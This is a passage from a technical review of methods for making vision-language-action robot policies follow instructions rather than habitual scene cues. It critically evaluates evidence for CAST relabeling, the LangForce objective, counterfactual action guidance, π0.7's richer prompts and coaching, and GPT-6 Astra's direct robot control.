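Success on the same five tasks fell to 4% when the 40 standard tasks were added to the training mixture. Hou and Zhao call this dilution. The standard tasks can mostly be solved by recognising the scene, so the few examples that require the instruction may have little influence on training. Another possible explanation is that the policy had less practice on the new tasks. Both runs lasted 200,000 steps, so if training drew on all tasks about equally, each new task got less than a seventh as many updates in the larger mixture. Keeping the number of updates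 per new task constant would separate the two explanations, but none of the five runs did so.

Neither explanation accounts for the run trained on 16 new tasks alone, which reached only 6.2% success. No standard tasks diluted its training data, and each task got nearly three times as many updates as in the 45-task run. π0.5 routinely learns 40 LIBERO tasks from human demonstrations, so the problem may be the scripted demonstrations or the training settings.

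The extra data also did little for tasks outside the mixture. Across all 59 new tasks, the original π0.5 succeeded 21.4% of the time, the 45-task version 22.8% and the 56-task version 20.4%. Success on changed destinations rose from zero to about 6% and 5%, respectively, while success on the standard tasks fell from 93.8% to 89.5% and 85.5%.

In the InstructMove results, π0.5 responded well to changed instructions after training on scenes with several plausible targets. This is evidence against Hou and Zhao's conclusion that current VLA models have a fundamental limitation in understanding varied instructions. Training on more tasks per scene can evidently work, at least for choosing objects. It remains unclear what share of the training data must require the instruction to identify the task.

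### New instructions for old recordings

Recording several tasks in every scene is expensive, so Glossop and colleagues add alternative tasks to existing recordings. Suppose a recording shows a robot putting corn in a pot, with a plate also on the table. Their method, CAST, first divides the recording into short segments, such as "pick up the corn" and "move the corn to the pot". At a boundary between segments, the VLM Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes another task that the scene allows, such as "put the corn on the plate". A second model converts this into a short command, "move the corn to the plate", and a policy trained on short commands generates the action for it.

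The training data now includes the same image with two instructions and a different action for each, so a policy that ignores the instruction can no longer fit the data well. The method depends on the short-command policy already following its commands, which is much easier to achieve because each command describes the next movement.

Glossop and colleagues justify the approach with a lower limit on how much the instruction adds to the image:

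I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

Here a is the action, ℓ is the instruction, o is the image, and c is the short command. If an image is paired with four equally common instructions, each with its own command, the first term is 2 bits and the second is zero. The instruction must then provide at least 2 bits of information about the action.

Any word that predicts the action counts towards the inequality, including the wrong one. A policy could learn the word "left" from "turn left towards the door" and never learn to find the door. This matters because the generated labels contain many errors. Eleven people checked 220 of the new instructions for a wheeled robot and judged about 70% correct. The main problem was how the movement related to the scene, and some movements would probably have caused a collision.

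CAST nevertheless did well on a test that needs language. Glossop and colleagues applied it to 60,000 Bridge recordings, generating 500,000 additional instructions with actions. They then trained two otherwise identical policies, one on this data and one on the ordinary labels. On a real robot arm, the two performed similarly when there were no distracting objects. With distractors, CAST roughly doubled the success rate, a gain of 27 percentage points over six tasks with ten trials each. The ordinary policy often wavered between two plausible actions, such as putting an object in the pot or on the cloth. These results are what one would expect if CAST improved the use of language and left dexterity unchanged.

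The alternative instructions may not be the only cause of the gain, because the CAST policy was also trained on far more examples and learned from the output of a policy that already followed short commands well. A control with the same number of extra examples but no alternative instructions would help isolate the effect of the instructions.

The method also worked on a wheeled robot, raising the success rate by 27 percentage points across 27 instructions such as "move along the wall on the left". But success fell from 63% to about 40% when a person walked in front of the robot, which often failed to return to its task after avoiding them. Glossop and colleagues suggest slow inference as one possible cause. Another possible cause is that CAST creates new actions but no new images, so the training data doesn't include views from partway through an alternative task.

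### Rewarding the policy for using the instruction

LangForce, a method by Lian and colleagues, changes the training objective but not the data. It trains a vision-only policy alongside the ordinary one and rewards the difference between them.

The design adds 64 learned tokens, called action queries, to the VLM's input. The action expert receives only what the VLM computes at these 64 positions. In this VLM, a token can take in information only from tokens that come before it, so the order of the input controls what the queries contain:

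- In the instructed branch, the order is image, instruction, queries. The queries can draw on both the image and the instruction.
- In the vision-only branch, the order is image, queries, instruction. The queries can draw on only the image.

Both branches use the same VLM and action expert, and both learn to predict the demonstrated action. In the vision-only branch, a stop-gradient keeps the action error from changing the VLM, so that the VLM doesn't learn visual shortcuts from it.

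The third part of the objective is a log-likelihood ratio:

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

This is the logarithm of the language term in Bayes' rule, and it is large when the action a reveals a lot about the instruction ℓ that the image v does not. The complete loss is

L = 0.7 · L_instructed + 0.3 · L_vision − 0.1 · R

where the first two terms are flow-matching errors and R is the log-likelihood ratio. Only the instructed branch runs on the robot, so the method doesn't slow it down.

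The version of R used in training differs from the derivation in an important way. It is

R = log p(ℓ | v, Q) − sg(log p(ℓ | v))

where Q stands for the queries from the vision-only branch and sg is the stop-gradient. The network computes Q from the image alone, so Q cannot contain anything about the demonstrated action that the image lacks. The second term is a constant as far as training is concerned. What remains is a reward for predicting the instruction from the image, which is close to the shortcut that the method is meant to prevent. It may still help for another reason, perhaps because it makes the queries collect information about the objects that instructions mention.

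Lian and colleagues tested the components on SimplerEnv:

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 55.2 |
| Ordinary policy, also trained to predict the instruction from the image | 56.9 |
| With action queries | 57.5 |
| With queries and both branches, but no likelihood ratio | 61.3 |
| Full LangForce | 66.5 |

The likelihood ratio, added in the last step, accounts for 5.2 of the 11.3 points gained. With 480 trials per version, chance could explain that 5.2-point difference. The baseline may also be less certain than it looks. Its success rates on the four tasks are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests it was tested on only 24 trials per task.

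SimplerEnv is a poor test of whether a policy uses language better, because the task can largely be inferred from the scene. The largest gain there, from 54.2% to 79.2%, was on putting an eggplant in a basket. RoboCasa has the same problem. LangForce raised success there from 47.8% to 52.6%, but a policy given no instructions already reached about 45%.

Other tests measure instruction following more directly. On LIBERO-Goal, success rose from 97.4% to 99.4%, but the test uses only the ten familiar sentences. On a real robot, Lian and colleagues trained policies on green, blue and yellow blocks, with several colours on the table at once, and then asked for a red block. LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, π0.5 in 7 and the ordinary policy in 2. The difference between LangForce and the ordinary policy is just large enough to be unlikely by chance. In another test, with four kinds of vegetable,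 LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary policy in 71. This is the strongest result, but success counts alone do not show whether LangForce was better at choosing the right vegetable or at picking it up.

Lian and colleagues also measured how well each model could predict LIBERO-Goal's instructions from the image. The average error was 9.47 nats per token for LangForce and 8.51 for the ordinary policy (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They interpret LangForce's higher error as evidence of healthy uncertainty about the task. But a model that knew the ten instructions and had no idea which one applied would have a total error of only 2.3 nats for a whole instruction. Both models do far worse than that, so the figures mostly show that neither can predict the text.

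LangForce has not been tested with a changed instruction in a scene where the policy has already learned a habitual action, which would be the natural test of its central claim. In tests by Park and colleagues, it made little use of guidance about how to move.

### Amplifying the instruction while the robot runs

Counterfactual action guidance, which Fang and colleagues propose, needs no change to the policy at all. At each step, the system predicts one action chunk with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

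a = a_blank + ω · (a_instructed − a_blank)

With ω = 0, the robot follows the vision-only prediction, and with ω = 1 it behaves like the ordinary policy. Suppose one number in the chunk is a sideways movement towards the habitual object. The prediction is 0.10 without the instruction and 0.04 with it, so the instruction reduces this movement but does not eliminate it. With ω = 1.5, the movement becomes 0.10 + 1.5 × (0.04 − 0.10) = 0.01, and the robot barely moves towards that object.

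Any ω above 1 produces an action outside the range of the two predictions. With ω = 3, the example gives −0.08, a movement in the opposite direction. The policy learned to imitate demonstrated movements, so a movement beyond both predictions may not be sensible. The formula also applies to every number in the chunk, including the gripper's height and opening, so it enlarges differences unrelated to choosing an object. Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance made handling worse. They settled on ω = 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more on vision.

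The blank prediction comes either from the same policy run with an empty instruction, which is the training-free version, or from a separate policy trained without language. The table gives average results on LIBERO-CF, in per cent, for the ordinary policy, then training-free guidance, then guidance with the separate policy.

| Policy | Touches the named object | Completes the instructed task | Completes the habitual task |
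|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 / 5.8 / 11.3 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 2.1 | 78.6 / 76.3 / 41.0 |
| π0 | 28.8 / 31.9 / 37.3 | 9.6 / 9.6 / 10.4 | 45.0 / 27.6 / 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 / 40.5 / 46.3 | 13.2 / 16.8 / 21.7 | 60.9 / 43.5 / 36.2 |

LIBERO-CF directly tests whether an instruction can override a policy's habitual behavior, so the gains for π0.5 are good evidence that guidance strengthens the effect of language. But even with the separate policy, π0.5 completes the instructed task in only about one trial in five.

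Guidance also reduces completion of the habitual task more than it increases completion of the instructed one. For π0.5, the habitual task's completion rate fell by 24.7 points while the instructed task's rose by only 8.5, so in many trials the robot completed neither. For OpenVLA-OFT, the habitual task's rate fell by 37.6 points and the instructed task's rose by 1.7.

The formula can explain these limits. If a policy makes nearly the same prediction with and without the instruction, guidance has almost nothing to amplify. If the instruction sends the arm to where the named object used to be, as it often does with the π policies, guidance will push it there more strongly. Fang and colleagues also note that guidance cannot supply a skill the policy lacks.

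The idea comes from image generators, where developers usually train one network with the text sometimes removed, so that it can predict both with and without text. After such training, π0.5 touched the named object in only 9.5% of CF-Spatial trials, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary policy. A training example without an instruction rewards the policy for guessing the task from the scene, so the procedure probably increased the reliance on the scene that it was supposed to reduce.

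On a real robot, guidance with a separate policy raised success by an average of 17.2 points. Guidance also helped when demonstrations were added. In the experiment that varied the number of demonstrations for four alternative tasks, the robot without guidance had succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one demonstration of each task and 22 with two. With guidance, it succeeded in 8, 20 and 30, so one demonstration with guidance worked nearly as well as two without it.

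The extra computing requirements are moderate. Predicting a chunk took about 130 milliseconds instead of 80. The separate policy raised the memory required from 8.5 to 16.5 gigabytes and took about three hours to train for LIBERO on eight H100 processors. The training-free version needs no extra memory, but it relies on the policy's output for an empty prompt, an input the policy was never trained on.

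### Richer prompts and more varied data

Physical Intelligence has taken a broader approach with π0.7, which it released in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a policy with about five billion parameters that was built to take much more than a task description. It has a VLM backbone, an action expert and a short visual memory, and it uses knowledge insulation to protect the backbone. A prompt can contain:

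- **The task and the next step**, such as "peel vegetables" and "pick up the peeler".
- **Subgoal images**, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later from up to three cameras.
- **Episode metadata**, meaning the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot makes a mistake in that segment.
- **The control mode**, which specifies whether the actions are joint movements or gripper movements.

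The metadata lets the team train on clumsy and failed attempts as well as good ones, because the policy can learn which behaviour goes with which label. When the robot runs, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. The team often leaves out parts of the prompt during training so that the policy can work with whatever is available. Subgoal images, for instance, appear in only a quarter of the training examples. They make training much easier, because the policy then only has to work out which movement leads from one picture to the next.

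A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters produces the subgoal images on the robot, using the current camera images and a text description of the next step to show the desired result. When these images help, the whole system follows instructions better, but this is weaker evidence that the policy itself connects words to actions, because the generator helps interpret the instruction.

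#### Instructions that go against the data

Ai and colleagues built two tests in which the instruction contradicts a pattern in the training data. In the data, a robot clearing a table puts rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In "Reverse Bussing", the robot is told to do the opposite with 12 objects and earns a point for each one it places correctly. A robot that repeated the training pattern would score zero, and one that chose containers at random would get about half the points, so a high score requires following the instruction.

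In "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", the robot must move a plate from the microwave to the fridge, although the demonstrations only show the opposite direction. But four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors, which the demonstrated task also involves, so a robot could earn two-thirds of the points without moving the plate.

π0.7 scored well above π0.5 and π0.6 on both tests. On the fridge task, the subgoal images were critical to its success. The results appear as bar charts without printed values, so exact comparisons with other methods are not possible.

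In further tests, the robot received sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than its predecessors did. On an office desk, all three policies handled simple requests such as "pick up the spoon". π0.7 did much better than the others on requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", and subgoal images improved its performance further.

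These are among the most encouraging results on instruction following, because most of the scenes offered many possible tasks. But π0.7 differs from the earlier policies in its memory, prompts and data, so it is unclear which of these was responsible. The experiments that isolate metadata measure dexterity, for example in folding laundry, rather than instruction following. The closest evidence comes from removing the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks, which hurt performance on simple unseen tasks, such as scooping rice into a cooker, far more than removing a random fifth did. This supports using varied data, but those tasks test whether a robot can do something new rather than whether it picks the requested task over another.

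The tests of π0.7 also don't cover fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks, after which earlier policies fail most badly. The habit in "Reverse Bussing" comes from one task within a huge and varied dataset. LIBERO-CF normally tests policies after narrow fine-tuning, but Ai and colleagues ran π0.7 without it. Users avoid the problem if they no longer need to fine-tune the policy, but if they still do, π0.7 might form the same habits as π0.5.

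#### Coaching a robot through a new task

A policy that follows short instructions can attempt long tasks it has never practised if a person directs each step. Ai and colleagues tested this with loading an air fryer, emptying one, and toasting a bagel, tasks for which they had collected no robot demonstrations. According to the accompanying announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the robot made a few false starts, did part of the task and never finished when it received only the overall request to load a sweet potato into the air fryer. It did much better with commands such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly with the same kind of coaching.

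Ai and colleagues also used the commands recorded in the coaching sessions to train a second model to issue the next command in the coach's place. On five tasks, the robot performed about as well with this model as with a human coach, and the training used no new demonstrations by remote control. Unlike the verbal corrections described earlier, these commands mostly name small tasks instead of explaining how to move.

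The coaching results are weaker evidence of language following than the "Reverse Bussing" results, because once the air fryer is open and the potato is in the gripper, the robot can get cues about the next step from the scene. Giving it a different feasible command at that moment would show how much it depends on the words.

The tasks may also be less new than they seem. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, as well as related examples in the public DROID data. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data they cannot be sure which tasks are unseen. They put success at 60–80% for tasks they consider unseen and over 90% for many familiar ones.

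### General-purpose models that control the robot directly

A model that never learned from scenes that each had only one task has no habit of reaching for a particular object. Until recently this advantage had little practical use, because general-purpose models could plan a robot's steps but needed another policy to carry them out. That changed in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), it can specify exactly where the gripper should move. It briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of π0.5 and other specialised policies.

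The ranking shows that a general-purpose model can compete with VLA policies at moving a robot. The ranking alone doesn't show that Astra follows instructions better, for the same reason that a high LIBERO score doesn't. There is reason to expect that it does, since general-purpose models follow complicated written requests in other settings, and an unusual request in a familiar kitchen should not trigger a memorised movement. Running Astra on LIBERO-CF or InstructMove and recording which object it reaches for would test this directly.

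Speed is the main obstacle. Williams reports that Astra pauses for seconds before each movement, which is far too slow for most robot tasks. π0.7 computes a chunk of 50 actions in 38 to 127 milliseconds on a single processor, and on most of its robots the chunk lasts one second. Astra is also too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would probably still need a small local model in case its internet connection failed. Researchers Williams interviewed disagree about whether models like Astra will replace specialised policies.

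Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to generate simulated environments and training data, which could help specialised policies in the meantime. If this works, Astra could supply demonstrations of many different tasks in the same scene, which human operators seldom record.
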